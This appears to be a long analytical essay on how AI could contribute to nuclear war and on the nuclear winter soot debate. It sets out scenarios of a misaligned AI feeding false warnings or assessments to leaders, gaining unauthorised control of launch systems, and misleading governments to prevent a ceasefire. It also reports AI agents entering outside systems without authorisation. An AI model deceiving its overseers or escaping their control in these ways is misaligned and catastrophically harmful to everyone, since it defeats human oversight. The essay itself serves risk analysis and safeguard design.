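Agahi gives an example from conventional warfare of the danger of trusting AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The strike resulted from faulty information, not from an AI pursuing its own goals, but human involvement did not prevent it.

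### An AI deceives the people who decide

American warning systems are well protected against ordinary faults. They compare two independent sources based on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A fault in one is unlikely to affect the other at the same moment.

Suppose each source gives a false warning one time in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together one time in a million. If a single AI system interprets both sources, an error in that system could affect both, and the chance of a false warning might return to one in a thousand. A deceptive system could produce false warnings from both sources deliberately, so these odds would not apply. Interpreting the two sources separately, with different software and different people, would preserve much of the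 benefit of having two.

The last check is human judgement, and the usual example is Stanislav Petrov's decision not to report the false alarm of 1983. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a report from him could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation. His superiors would also have had to believe the warning, so he was probably not the only person who could have prevented a war.

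Petrov doubted the warning because it showed only a small number of missiles and came from an untested system. An officer would not have those reasons for doubt if the warning looked like a plausible attack and came from a system with a long record of accuracy. An officer in a crisis would also have more reason to expect an attack.

A crisis can greatly change how believable a warning is. Suppose a warning is a thousand times more likely to appear during a real attack than at other times. In peacetime, an officer might put the chance of an attack at one in 100,000 before seeing the warning. Seeing it should raise that estimate to about 1 per cent, so the officer should assume the warning is false. At the height of a crisis, the officer might start from one in 100, and the same warning should raise the estimate to about 91 per cent. The officer could therefore reason correctly both times,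 dismissing the alarm in peacetime and believing it in the crisis.

Waiting is a better defence against a false report of incoming missiles than trying to judge whether the report is true, because within about half an hour it will be clear that nothing has landed. An American president can wait without necessarily losing the ability to retaliate, since missiles on submarines might survive a real attack. For this reason, some analysts want the United States to give up the option of launching promptly. Others answer that the option strengthens deterrence and that a president would be unlikely to treat ambiguous data as proof of an all-out attack.

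Waiting would not expose every deception. In Feaver's other situation, where the president wakes the military, nobody needs to report any missiles. A leader might decide to use nuclear weapons first after weeks of misleading assessments of an enemy's intentions. Radar cannot check those intentions, and the assessments would not be disproved if time passed without an attack. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Commanders might seek to change an order that conflicted with the laws of war, but there is otherwise no legal barrier to the president ordering first use.

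This kind of deception would be slow, giving people more chances to discover it. Intelligence agencies, diplomats and allies would have their own information, and some would probably disagree with the AI. The deception would be most dangerous in a government that relied on the same few AI systems for most of its analysis, because assessments that seemed independent might come from the same source.

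### Why a human in the loop does not remove the danger

Neither kind of deception would break the rule, because a person would still make the final decision. The president might fully control the process, authenticate the order correctly and still start a war for reasons an AI had invented.

The rule is still useful because an AI would have to persuade somebody instead of acting directly. It would be more useful if several people had to agree, especially if they relied on different sources of information. The American system gives the final choice to one person so that it can work quickly. Bills before Congress would restrict the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. They are meant mainly to restrain reckless presidents, but requiring more people to agree would also make it harder for an AI to cause a launch by deception.

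The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depended on AI assessments, or if AI left so little time to decide that people needed AI to keep up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

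### An AI gains unauthorised control

An AI that tried to launch weapons itself would face the most barriers. It would have to defeat the authentication that protects launch orders, and crews would still have to carry those orders out. The *Defense Primer* gives one estimate that the American command and communications network consists of about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, run by several parts of the armed forces. Getting into one system would not give the AI control of the rest. The AI would probably also have to persuade people to help it at some stage.

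These barriers could weaken as governments replace old equipment. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that maintaining and modernising the American network would cost $154 billion over the following ten years. Defence officials have discussed integrating it with the systems that control conventional forces, and have sought to use commercial technology. New equipment may be more secure, but more connections give defenders more to protect. Congress requires a yearly assessment of how well the network would withstand cyberattacks.

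In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) gained access to outside computer systems without authorisation several times. These incidents show that agents can break into ordinary connected systems without being told to, but they do not show that agents could get into isolated military networks or make a crew launch a weapon.

This is probably the least likely of RAND's three routes for now. Deception doesn't require access to the weapons and leaves people to carry out the launch, so it would suit an AI that was much better at persuasion than at breaking into military networks.

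### What governments have promised

In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it does not cover the warnings and assessments on which a leader would base that decision.

The Biden administration went further in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, it promised that people would take part in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions" on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the promise appears to cover intelligence and early warning too. But a later administration can change this policy.

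American law is weaker than some accounts suggest. AI Frontiers lists section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but the *Defense Primer* describes it as a policy statement that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include checking that messages come from the people in command, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a presidential order. Section 1638 covers more than the Biden–Xi statement, but "should not" states an aim and sets no penalty. The primer, updated in January 2026 after Congress had passed the next year's defence act, still cites section 1638 as the relevant provision.

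The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in late 2025. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome, but argues that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than agreements on either subject alone.

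The United States and China have continued to talk, and the American account of Xi's September 2026 visit to Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. It recommends judging them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation.

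Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would extend the 2024 principle to conventional war. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and China's news agency reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

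Schwartz and Horowitz report that the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. Russia has not, although it has the largest arsenal and inherited Perimeter. The existing commitments mainly address the danger of a government handing the decision to a machine. They do much less about deception, and a misaligned AI would not be bound by any of them.

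### Looking for weaknesses before an AI finds them

Governments can also test their own safeguards. A fail-safe review independently examines nuclear weapons and the systems around them for ways that accidents, mistakes or unauthorised actions could lead to their use. Congress ordered one in the defence act for fiscal 2022, with specific attention to cyber risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to hold such reviews periodically and to cover AI in them.

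It argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that a system would behave largely as designed, that testing could show whether it was reliable, and that human judgement would remain central. A misaligned AI could break all three, since it might behave well in tests and mislead the people meant to catch its errors. Reviewers would therefore need to ask what would happen if a trusted AI system deliberately gave false information, and whether anyone could find out in time without using that system.

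The Arms Control Association suggests technical talks between nuclear states on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. It also recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. Firebreaks would mainly help against machines that act on their own, while slower retaliation would help more against deception because leaders would have time to discover that a reported attack was false.

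## How much would smoke from nuclear war cool the climate?

Suppose that India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized nuclear weapons over the other's cities. One group of scientists expects about 5 Tg of soot to reach the stratosphere and cool the world by more than 1°C for several years. Another group modelled the same war and found that about 0.2 Tg would reach the stratosphere, with little effect on the climate. The groups disagree mainly about what would happen in the first few hours, as the cities burned and the smoke rose.

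### The formula behind the estimates

The estimates multiply five quantities:

Soot in the stratosphere = number of fires × burned area × fuel burned per square metre × soot yield × fraction reaching the stratosphere

The soot yield is the mass of soot that each kilogram of burning fuel gives off. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, suggests comparing studies in much this way, using a method developed for forest fires. It also separates the fuel present from the share that burns.

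As an illustration, take 100 fires of 13 km² each, slightly larger than the one at Hiroshima:

1. The fires cover 1.3 billion square metres.
2. If 200 kg of fuel burns on each square metre, the total is 260 Tg of fuel.
3. With a soot yield of 2 per cent, that fuel gives off 5.2 Tg of soot.
4. If 80 per cent of the soot survives the rain and reaches the stratosphere, 4.2 Tg arrives there.

With a tenth of the fuel, the estimate falls to about 0.4 Tg. The true figure could be lower still, because a fire with less fuel is weaker and its smoke doesn't rise as high, so a smaller fraction of the soot would reach the stratosphere.

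### Would every explosion start a firestorm?

The fireball of a one-megaton weapon gives off most of its heat in about ten seconds, igniting paper, fabric and wood kilometres away. The blast wave starts more fires by breaking gas lines and damaging equipment. It also knocks down buildings, and the rubble can bury fuel and slow the burning.

Researchers have used the firestorms of the Second World War to work out the conditions that a firestorm needs:

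- at least 39 kg of fuel per square metre
- at least half of the buildings on fire at once
- wind slower than 3.6 metres per second
- a fire larger than about 1.3 km²

The fuel threshold is one estimate of how much fuel Hiroshima contained, so a firestorm might be possible with less. Still, the National Academies committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions. Most studies assume that every explosion causes a firestorm, which the committee considers unlikely.

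The only two nuclear attacks in history caused different fires. Hiroshima had a firestorm, while the fire at Nagasaki burned about a quarter as much area. Possible reasons include hills that shielded parts of Nagasaki from the heat, gaps that stopped the fire from spreading, and a shortage of fuel.

A city without a firestorm could still burn in a conflagration, a fire whose front moves with the wind. Owen Toon, one of the TTAPS scientists, and his colleagues argue that conflagrations might eventually burn as much fuel as firestorms and send smoke as high.

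### How much is there to burn?

TTAPS assumed 100 kg of fuel per square metre in city centres and 30 kg in the suburbs. In 2007 Toon and colleagues instead estimated fuel from population, at 11 tonnes per person. By that rule, a district with the 200 kg per square metre in the example above would have about 18,000 people per square kilometre.

Surveys of buildings usually give lower figures. American cities average 14 to 21 kg of fuel per square metre, counting open ground. Residential districts average 13 kg, commercial districts 24 kg and industrial districts 44 kg, so only the industrial average exceeds the firestorm threshold. But older studies put some city centres at 234 to 625 kg. A weapon that exploded over a dense centre could therefore burn many times more fuel than one over a suburb.

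The amount of fuel in Indian cities is harder to assess. Surveys in Kanpur in the early 1990s found an average of 30 kg of fuel per square metre of floor in homes and 19 kg in offices. Such homes would have to cover all the land and stand nearly seven storeys high to reach 200 kg per square metre of ground. Indian households may own more furniture and plastic now, but the fuel per square metre of floor would have to be several times higher to match the example.

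Population is also an unreliable guide to how much fuel a city contains. A study of Washington, D.C. found between 3.2 and 37.9 tonnes of fuel per person, depending on land use. An office district, for instance, can have few residents but a lot of fuel. *Urban Fuel Loads in Potential Nuclear Targets* describes an alternative method that sorts a city's buildings by type, gives each type a fuel density from published surveys, and uses the result in a model of how fire spreads.

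### How much soot does the fuel produce?

Forest fires give off about 0.5 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. Burning buildings give off about 7.7 grams, and burning oil gives off between 39 and 53 grams. Toon and colleagues assumed 20 grams for cities in their 2019 study, 2.6 times the figure for buildings and about 40 times the figure for forests.

Their number could still be right, because nobody has measured the soot from a burning city centre. Most measurements of burning buildings come from small experimental fires, usually in enclosed spaces, and the amount of soot changes with temperature and air supply. But using the measured value for buildings would give an estimate less than half as large for the same fire.

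### Getting past the rain

Rain typically removes smoke from the lower atmosphere within about a week. Fresh soot repels water, but over a day or two it picks up coatings that attract water and make it easier for clouds to remove.

The cooling from soot depends much more on how high the soot rises than on the total amount. Wildfires worldwide emit an estimated 1.9 to 3.9 Tg of soot every year, not much less than the 5 Tg in some nuclear war scenarios. They don't cause a nuclear winter because most of their soot stays low and rain soon washes it out.

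Large, intense fires send smoke higher, and strong winds keep it lower. Moist air also lifts smoke, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses, which can raise a plume by several kilometres. Simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced much lower plumes when the researchers halved the moisture in the air. But condensation also forms clouds, which may rain out some of the soot as it rises.

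Soot that reaches the upper part of the lower atmosphere can keep rising as sunlight warms it, which scientists call self-lofting. The fire therefore doesn't have to lift the smoke all the way to the stratosphere.

### Evidence from real fires

The Hamburg firestorm of 1943 sent smoke to an estimated 9 to 12 km, around the bottom of the stratosphere. The height of the plume from Hiroshima, the only nuclear firestorm in history, is uncertain. The most important number for estimating cooling is how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and nobody measured it for either fire.

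The 1991 oil fires in Kuwait tested a related prediction. Iraqi forces set more than 600 wells alight, and Carl Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of Asia. The sky over the Gulf darkened and temperatures there fell, but little smoke reached the stratosphere and the wider disruption did not happen. Sagan later acknowledged that he had been wrong.

The Kuwait oil fires produced plenty of soot, since burning oil is much sootier than burning buildings. But the wells burned as hundreds of separate fires, without the single powerful column of a firestorm. The fires are therefore good evidence that a lot of soot is not enough by itself to cool the climate, but weaker evidence about how high the smoke from a burning city would rise.

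Large wildfires have since confirmed that self-lofting happens. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of smoke from the 2017 Canadian fires rising well into the stratosphere. Smoke from the 2019–20 Australian fires climbed from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020, and some of it reached 35 km.

The National Academies committee used the Australian fires to estimate the last term in the formula, the fraction of smoke that reaches the stratosphere. The fires produced about 7.5 Tg of smoke particles, of which about 1.1 Tg reached the stratosphere. After allowing for the wide uncertainty in both numbers, the committee put the average fraction at 28 per cent, plus or minus 27 percentage points. The fraction was probably higher for the most intense fires, because some of the others did not form the storm clouds that carry smoke highest.

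These fires confirm the process, but on a much smaller scale. About 2.5 per cent of the Australian smoke was soot, so roughly 0.03 Tg of soot reached the stratosphere, less than a hundredth of the amount in a 5 Tg war. Smoke from buildings contains a much larger share of soot and should rise faster. But some nuclear war simulations have treated the smoke as pure soot, which would make the simulated smoke rise too fast and stay up too long.

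The table applies published inputs to the same 100 fires of 13 km²:

| Inputs | Fuel burned per m² | Soot yield | Fraction reaching the stratosphere | Soot in the stratosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 200 kg | 2% | 80% | 4.2 Tg |
| Hamburg's fuel | 156 kg | 2% | 80% | 3.2 Tg |
| Hiroshima's fuel | 39 kg | 2% | 80% | 0.8 Tg |
| Hiroshima's fuel, measured yield for buildings, Australian fraction | 39 kg | 0.77% | 28% | 0.1 Tg |

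The highest result is nearly 40 times the lowest, although the number and size of the fires are the same in every row. The last row is probably too low for a firestorm, because a firestorm would lift smoke more effectively than an average wildfire. The result in the first row is possible only if 100 places each have more fuel than Hamburg had.

### The dispute over Los Alamos's estimate

The high estimates come mainly from a group that includes Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock. In 2007 the group calculated that a war between India and Pakistan using 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons would produce about 6.6 Tg of soot. About 5 Tg would remain after rain removed the rest, lowering the global average temperature by 1.25°C for several years. In 2019 Toon and colleagues raised the soot estimate for such a war to between 16 and 47 Tg, assuming that both countries would have more weapons, and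 in some cases more powerful ones, by 2025. In the same year Coupe and colleagues modelled the effects of 150 Tg of soot from a war between the United States and Russia. Schiff calls this a replay of TTAPS with updated arsenals and modern climate models.

Jon Reisner of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, doubted that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. *A Preliminary Examination of the Injection of Soot into the Stratosphere* (Reisner, 2015) had already identified the fraction that gets there as a primary influence on the climate effect. In 2018 he and his colleagues simulated the fire and the rising smoke in detail, then scaled the result up to 100 explosions in India and Pakistan. They assumed only about 10 kg of fuel per square metre, partly because many buildings in those countries are concrete.

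In the study's worst case, where the blast left no rubble to smother the flames, the fires produced 3.69 Tg of soot, but only about 0.2 Tg reached the stratosphere. The researchers concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely.

The two groups disagree much more about how much fuel would burn than about the soot totals, 3.69 Tg and 5 Tg. Reisner's team assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel turned into soot, which the National Academies describe as equivalent to a yield of 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, so less than 4 Tg of fuel burned. At Toon's yield of 20 grams, 5 Tg of soot requires 250 Tg of fuel, nearly 70 times as much. With a realistic yield, the Los Alamos fires would have produced very little soot.

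Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the simulated area had far too little fuel to represent a dense city, and that the simulation stopped after only 40 minutes. The wartime Hamburg fire supports their point about time, since it took two to three hours to peak and burned for five or six.

Reisner's team responded with more simulations, including one with 726 kg of fuel per square metre that produced a firestorm with winds of nearly 180 metres per second. The team still did not expect the war they were studying to cause a nuclear winter. One critic considers it a warning sign that the model lifts so little soot into the stratosphere even with abundant fuel, but concedes that combustion is extremely hard to simulate.

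In 2020, Wagman and colleagues at Livermore simulated the same war with different amounts of fuel. With 10 kg of fuel per square metre, the smoke stayed in the lower and middle atmosphere, rain soon removed it, and the climate hardly changed. More intense fires sent more smoke higher and had larger effects on the climate. These results suggest that much of the dispute comes from how much fuel the studies assume rather than from the climate models.

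Los Alamos's fuel load of 10 kg looks too low for a typical target, since it is below the average for American cities even when their streets and gardens are included. The 160 kg or more in some high estimates looks too high. It matches Hamburg, but the Kanpur surveys give little reason to expect that much across a whole South Asian fire zone. For 100 small weapons, a total between 0.2 and 5 Tg seems more likely than either extreme, though a few especially dense targets could push it towards the upper end.

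### From soot to cold

The amount of particles left in the air after a large tropical volcanic eruption falls to about 37 per cent of its previous level every two years. If soot declined at the same rate, 5 Tg would take a little over three years to fall below 1 Tg, and 150 Tg would take ten years. Soot might last longer because it absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which lifts it higher (self-lofting). *Climate and Smoke* also reports that this heating stabilises the upper atmosphere, which makes it harder for the soot to come down.

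One of the main climate models in this research may underestimate how long soot would last. According to the National Academies, air leaves many parts of the model's stratosphere sooner than measurements suggest.

In simulations by Toon, Robock and others, the smallest and largest wars had these effects on farmland at their worst:

| Soot | Loss of sunlight | Average cooling of farmland |
|---|---|---|
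| 5 Tg | 10 watts per m² | 1.5°C |
| 150 Tg | 130 watts per m² | 14.8°C |

Thirty times as much soot causes only about ten times as much cooling, because extra smoke makes little difference once the sky is dark. For comparison, the world was about 5°C cooler during the last ice age than it is now. Farmland cools more than the global average because the oceans hold a lot of heat and change temperature slowly. For the same reason, the oceans could stay cold for decades after the smoke clears.

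Rainfall would begin to change within about two weeks. A cooler surface evaporates less water, and the summer monsoons that much of Asia's farming relies on would weaken. Soot would also heat the stratosphere, in some simulations by up to 80°C at certain heights. This heating would speed up the reactions that destroy ozone, and more ultraviolet light would then reach crops and people as the smoke thinned.

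Climate models have their own weaknesses, especially in how clouds respond to so much smoke. But for 150 Tg of soot, Coupe's team got results similar to those of a 2007 model. Modellers disagree much less about whether the world would cool once they assume a given amount of soot high in the atmosphere.

### Harvests and famine

The best-known estimate of the famine is a 2022 study in the journal Nature Food, led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University. She told Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* that "a large percent of the people will be starving". Her team fed six amounts of soot into models of the climate, crops and fisheries:

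| Soot | Weapons on urban targets | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
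| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

The first five rows represent wars between India and Pakistan. The last represents attacks on seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

The two largest simulated wars use more weapons than the countries are likely to fire at cities. The war between India and Pakistan uses 500 weapons, but the two countries have about 360 warheads between them. The war in the last row uses 4,400 weapons, more than the 4,012 that all nuclear states have deployed, and in a real war many weapons would be aimed at missile silos and bases instead of cities.

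Xia's team assumed that people had eaten all stored food by the second year and that countries had stopped trading food. They also assumed that half of the grain normally fed to animals went to people instead, and that each country gave as many people as possible enough food to survive, 1,911 kilocalories a day, and gave everyone else nothing. The last column shows the number of people who got nothing, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

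The smallest war's famine depends at least as much on the halt in trade as on the cold. The researchers calculated that ending trade in 2010, with no war and no loss of harvests, would have left about 5 per cent of people without enough food grown in their own country. That is roughly 350 million people, more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg row, which assumes that people also eat some of the animal feed.

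Harvests would fall by about 7 per cent in the first five years after a 5 Tg war, a larger drop than any in world food production since records began in 1961. The remaining food would still be enough for everyone if it were shared evenly. Even at 47 Tg there could be enough if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food worldwide. Governments would be unlikely to manage this after a nuclear war, but many of the deaths in the middle rows would result from how people distributed the remaining food.

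With 150 Tg of smoke, sharing food could no longer prevent mass starvation. Crop production would fall by around 90 per cent in the third and fourth years, and in most countries fewer than a quarter of people would survive the second year. Australia and New Zealand would do much better, though large numbers of refugees might arrive.

The study leaves out several ways of adapting, such as planting hardier crops, building greenhouses and producing food from seaweed or microbes. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage to crops from ultraviolet light, and radioactive contamination. Including adaptation would lower the estimated harm and including the other factors would raise it, but nobody knows which effect would be larger.

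Later crop modelling gives similar losses for a given amount of soot. In a 2025 study, Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University estimated that world maize production would fall by about 7 per cent after a small regional war and by about 80 per cent after a global one. Ultraviolet damage would increase the larger loss. Planting varieties suited to shorter, cooler seasons would recover part of that loss, if farmers could get the seed in time.

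In Xia's worst case, 80 per cent of people would have no food, whereas Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than 25 per cent. His guess could be right only if the war produced much less soot, or people adapted much better, than her team assumed. Even in Xia's worst case, more than a billion people would have enough to eat, which is consistent with RAND's conclusion that a nuclear winter would probably not cause extinction.

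### What the official reviews have settled

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided, and the National Academies report did not end the disagreement. The report's committee ran no models and did not estimate temperatures or death tolls for particular wars. Among the physical steps, it found the most uncertainty in the fire and its emissions, which are also the steps that Los Alamos and its critics disagree about.

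The committee did propose more realistic wars for others to model, using 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, plus a single explosion. It thought countries would probably use about half of their arsenals, whereas some earlier studies assumed they would use all of them. It also wanted scenarios to include targets outside cities. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members urged researchers to look at the "realm of possible outcomes" and pay less attention to extreme cases.

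The committee's main recommendation was comparison projects in which different teams would model the same war with the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming. A comparison would show how much of the disagreement came from the models themselves, but not how much fuel a city contains. That requires surveys of buildings and measurements of large urban fires, which the committee also recommended.

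In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, the first such UN study since the 1980s. The Secretary-General appointed the members in July 2025, and the panel is due to report in 2027. An article in Common Dreams argued that more research was needed to fill important gaps in knowledge. The panel can bring together the existing evidence, but it will face the same shortage of data on burning cities.

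### How much soot makes an autumn or a winter?

No official boundary separates nuclear autumn from nuclear winter. The damage to food supplies in Xia's study suggests a rough division:

| Soot in the stratosphere | Likely effect | Suitable name |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1 Tg | Little or no global effect that anyone could tell apart from normal weather | Neither |
| About 1 to 15 Tg | Cooling of perhaps 1 to 3°C on farmland, with world food supplies down by up to about a fifth | Nuclear autumn |
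| About 15 to 50 Tg | World food supplies down by between a quarter and a half | Depends on the region |
| Above about 50 Tg | Farming fails across most of the northern mid-latitudes for several years | Nuclear winter |

The middle range needs no single name because the damage would vary so much between countries. With 27 Tg of smoke, no trade and no change in how people feed their animals, the food available would fall by 83 per cent in Russia and 2 per cent in India.

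A large war could cause a nuclear winter or a nuclear autumn, depending on how much soot it produced. Under the assumptions behind Xia's largest case, and if soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, the National Academies' war with 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 Tg of soot, enough for a nuclear winter. If those assumptions overstated the soot by a factor of ten, which is possible given the fuel surveys and measured soot yields, the same war would produce about 7 Tg and cause a nuclear autumn. Aiming half the warheads at targets outside cities would reduce either figure.

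## How would a nuclear war started by an AI differ from one started by people?

If the weapons, targets and weather were the same, a nuclear war started by an AI would set the same city fires as one started by people, and the smoke would cool the planet by the same amount. Scientists would be just as uncertain about the amount of cooling. The two wars could differ only in where the weapons fell, how long the fighting lasted, or what happened to the survivors.

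### Could an AI choose more damaging targets?

Military planners mostly want to stop an enemy from fighting, so they target its forces, commanders and supporting industry. They often assign several warheads to an important target in case one fails. An attacker that wanted to damage the climate would instead choose targets with a lot of material to burn, so it would prefer a dense city to a missile silo surrounded by wheat fields.

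The war scenarios that the National Academies committee proposed in 2025 give a rough idea of how much this could matter. The committee assumed that attackers would aim most warheads at military sites, usually outside urban areas, and it defined urban areas as places with more than 100,000 people.

| War | Warheads used | In or near urban areas | Urban explosions if every warhead hit a city |
|---|---|---|---|
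| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 5 times as many |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 | 2.2 times as many |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 7.5 times as many |

The soot would increase by less than the last column suggests, because the attacker would hit the densest districts first. If each of the 1,600 extra urban explosions in the largest war burned half as much fuel as each of the original 400, soot from city fires would triple instead of quintupling.

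Overlapping fires would reduce the gain further, since a second explosion can't burn the same building again. The National Academies list overlap among the uncertainties in any smoke estimate. It is also unclear whether explosions minutes or days apart would strengthen or weaken each other's fires.

Climate scientists have already modelled something close to an attack designed to produce soot. The 150 Tg case, the largest in Xia's famine study, assumes that 4,400 weapons hit cities. An anonymous forum commenter, Delta_this, points out that to produce that much soot, the explosions must not overlap and must all cause firestorms. An AI trying to cause the worst possible nuclear winter would therefore be aiming for the published worst case for a human war, and would struggle to reach it with the 4,012 warheads now deployed.

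An AI would probably have far fewer warheads to work with. Only about half of the deployed warheads are on high alert, and preparing the rest would take time and the cooperation of many people. Others would be in reserve or under maintenance, which is partly why the committee expected countries to use only about half of their arsenals. An AI that somehow controlled one country's arsenal would also not control the other side's reply, because the attacked country would fire at targets its own planners had chosen.

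An AI that caused a war by deception might not change the targets. A president who believed a false warning would choose from war plans that people had already prepared. Only an AI with direct control of the weapons could redirect them, which is probably the hardest route to a launch. AI tools that help with targeting might gradually distort the plans, but planners would have years to notice that their plans left an enemy's missiles untouched.

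A deceptive AI would have more influence over which countries fought. In the committee's scenarios, a war between the United States and Russia involves 13 times as many warheads as one between India and Pakistan, which is a bigger difference than perfect retargeting could make. But frightened leaders can also start the larger war without an AI.

These limits depend on the size of today's arsenals. Carl Shulman, who researches AI and catastrophic risks, has calculated that the United States and China could build up to millions of warheads in about a decade if they devoted as large a share of their economies to defence as the superpowers did in the 1950s and spent half of it on nuclear weapons. If AI and robots made economies grow much faster, the two countries could build even more. An AI that wanted a larger arsenal might encourage an arms race first, but it would then have to wait for years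 and risk people discovering its aims.

### How would the worst case compare with the asteroid?

Vermeer argued in Scientific American that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. He based this partly on a comparison with the ash from the asteroid that hit what is now Mexico 66 million years ago. About 75 per cent of species disappeared after that impact, including every dinosaur except the birds. Estimates of the soot the asteroid produced range from only a few times as much as a nuclear war could produce to vastly more.

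Bardeen, Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *On transient climate change at the Cretaceous−Paleogene boundary*, simulated the effects of 15,000 Tg of soot, 100 times as much as in the 150 Tg war. This is the estimated total in a layer of soot found around the world. In the simulation, land cooled by up to 28°C and the oceans by up to 11°C. According to *Climate change from soot injections at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, a summary of the study by the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), sunlight at the surface fell below 1 per cent of normal for almost two years, too little for plants to photosynthesise.

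A 150 Tg war would be much less dark. At its worst, it would remove about 130 watts of sunlight per square metre of farmland, compared with a normal global average of about 200, so plants might receive about a third of their usual light. Most crops would still fail because of the cold, but the food chain would not break down completely. Owen Toon, who has produced some of the highest estimates of soot from nuclear war, was also on Bardeen's team, so the gap doesn't come from comparing the work of opposing research groups.

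Kaiho and Oshima (2017), in *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, used a far lower estimate. They argued that the important soot came from burning rock at the impact site and that wildfire smoke did not reach the stratosphere. By their estimate, the impact threw out about 1,500 Tg of soot, and 350 Tg of it spread through the stratosphere, enough to cool the land by 10 to 16°C and cause a mass extinction. Their figure of 350 Tg is only 2.3 times the stratospheric soot from the largest modelled nuclear war.

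Kaiho and Oshima also calculated the effects of the same asteroid hitting other places. Where it left between 59 and 230 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, the land cooled by 6 to 13°C and they expected no mass extinction. The soot from the 150 Tg war falls within this range. But nuclear winter simulations suggest that 150 Tg would cool farmland by almost 15°C, as much as the land cooled in Kaiho and Oshima's mass extinction case. The figures come from different climate models and cover different areas of land, so they don't show which event would be colder.

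The asteroid also did damage that a nuclear war could not. According to NCAR, vaporised rock fell back through the atmosphere and gave off enough heat to ignite plants and kill exposed animals around the world. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, a 2025 paper, estimates that the impact also released about 67,000 Tg of sulphur, about a fifth of earlier estimates. Sulphur forms particles that reflect sunlight, which would have added to the cooling.

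These differences weaken the Federation of American Scientists page's comparison of a nuclear famine to the extinction of the dinosaurs. The two would be close only if the highest nuclear estimate and the lowest asteroid estimate were both right. Even then, humans would not necessarily be among the species that died out, because they can store food, heat buildings and move to warmer coasts. Vermeer's conclusion is still probably correct, although the asteroid comparison is less reassuring than a hundredfold gap suggests.

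### Could people stop the war?

A war that ends early produces less smoke. In theory, nuclear states escalate in steps, and the war stops when one side decides not to escalate further. In the National Academies committee's largest scenario, a regional war using 500 weapons is followed by much larger attacks using another 1,500. If the two sides stopped after the regional war, they would use a quarter of the weapons.

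There is little evidence that leaders could manage this. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports second-hand that American military wargames usually end once one side has used a nuclear weapon and escalation has begun, because nobody is prepared to say how to stop it. Japan surrendered after two nuclear attacks in 1945, but it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. No one has had to negotiate an end to a war in which both sides were using nuclear weapons.

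If an AI deceived two governments into war, their leaders would still decide whether to continue. The AI could make stopping harder by continuing to mislead them, for example by convincing each side that the other was using a ceasefire to prepare another attack. In the committee's largest scenario, preventing a pause after the regional stage would make the war four times as large. That could cause as much extra damage as redirecting the weapons towards cities, and the AI could prevent the pause without controlling any missiles.

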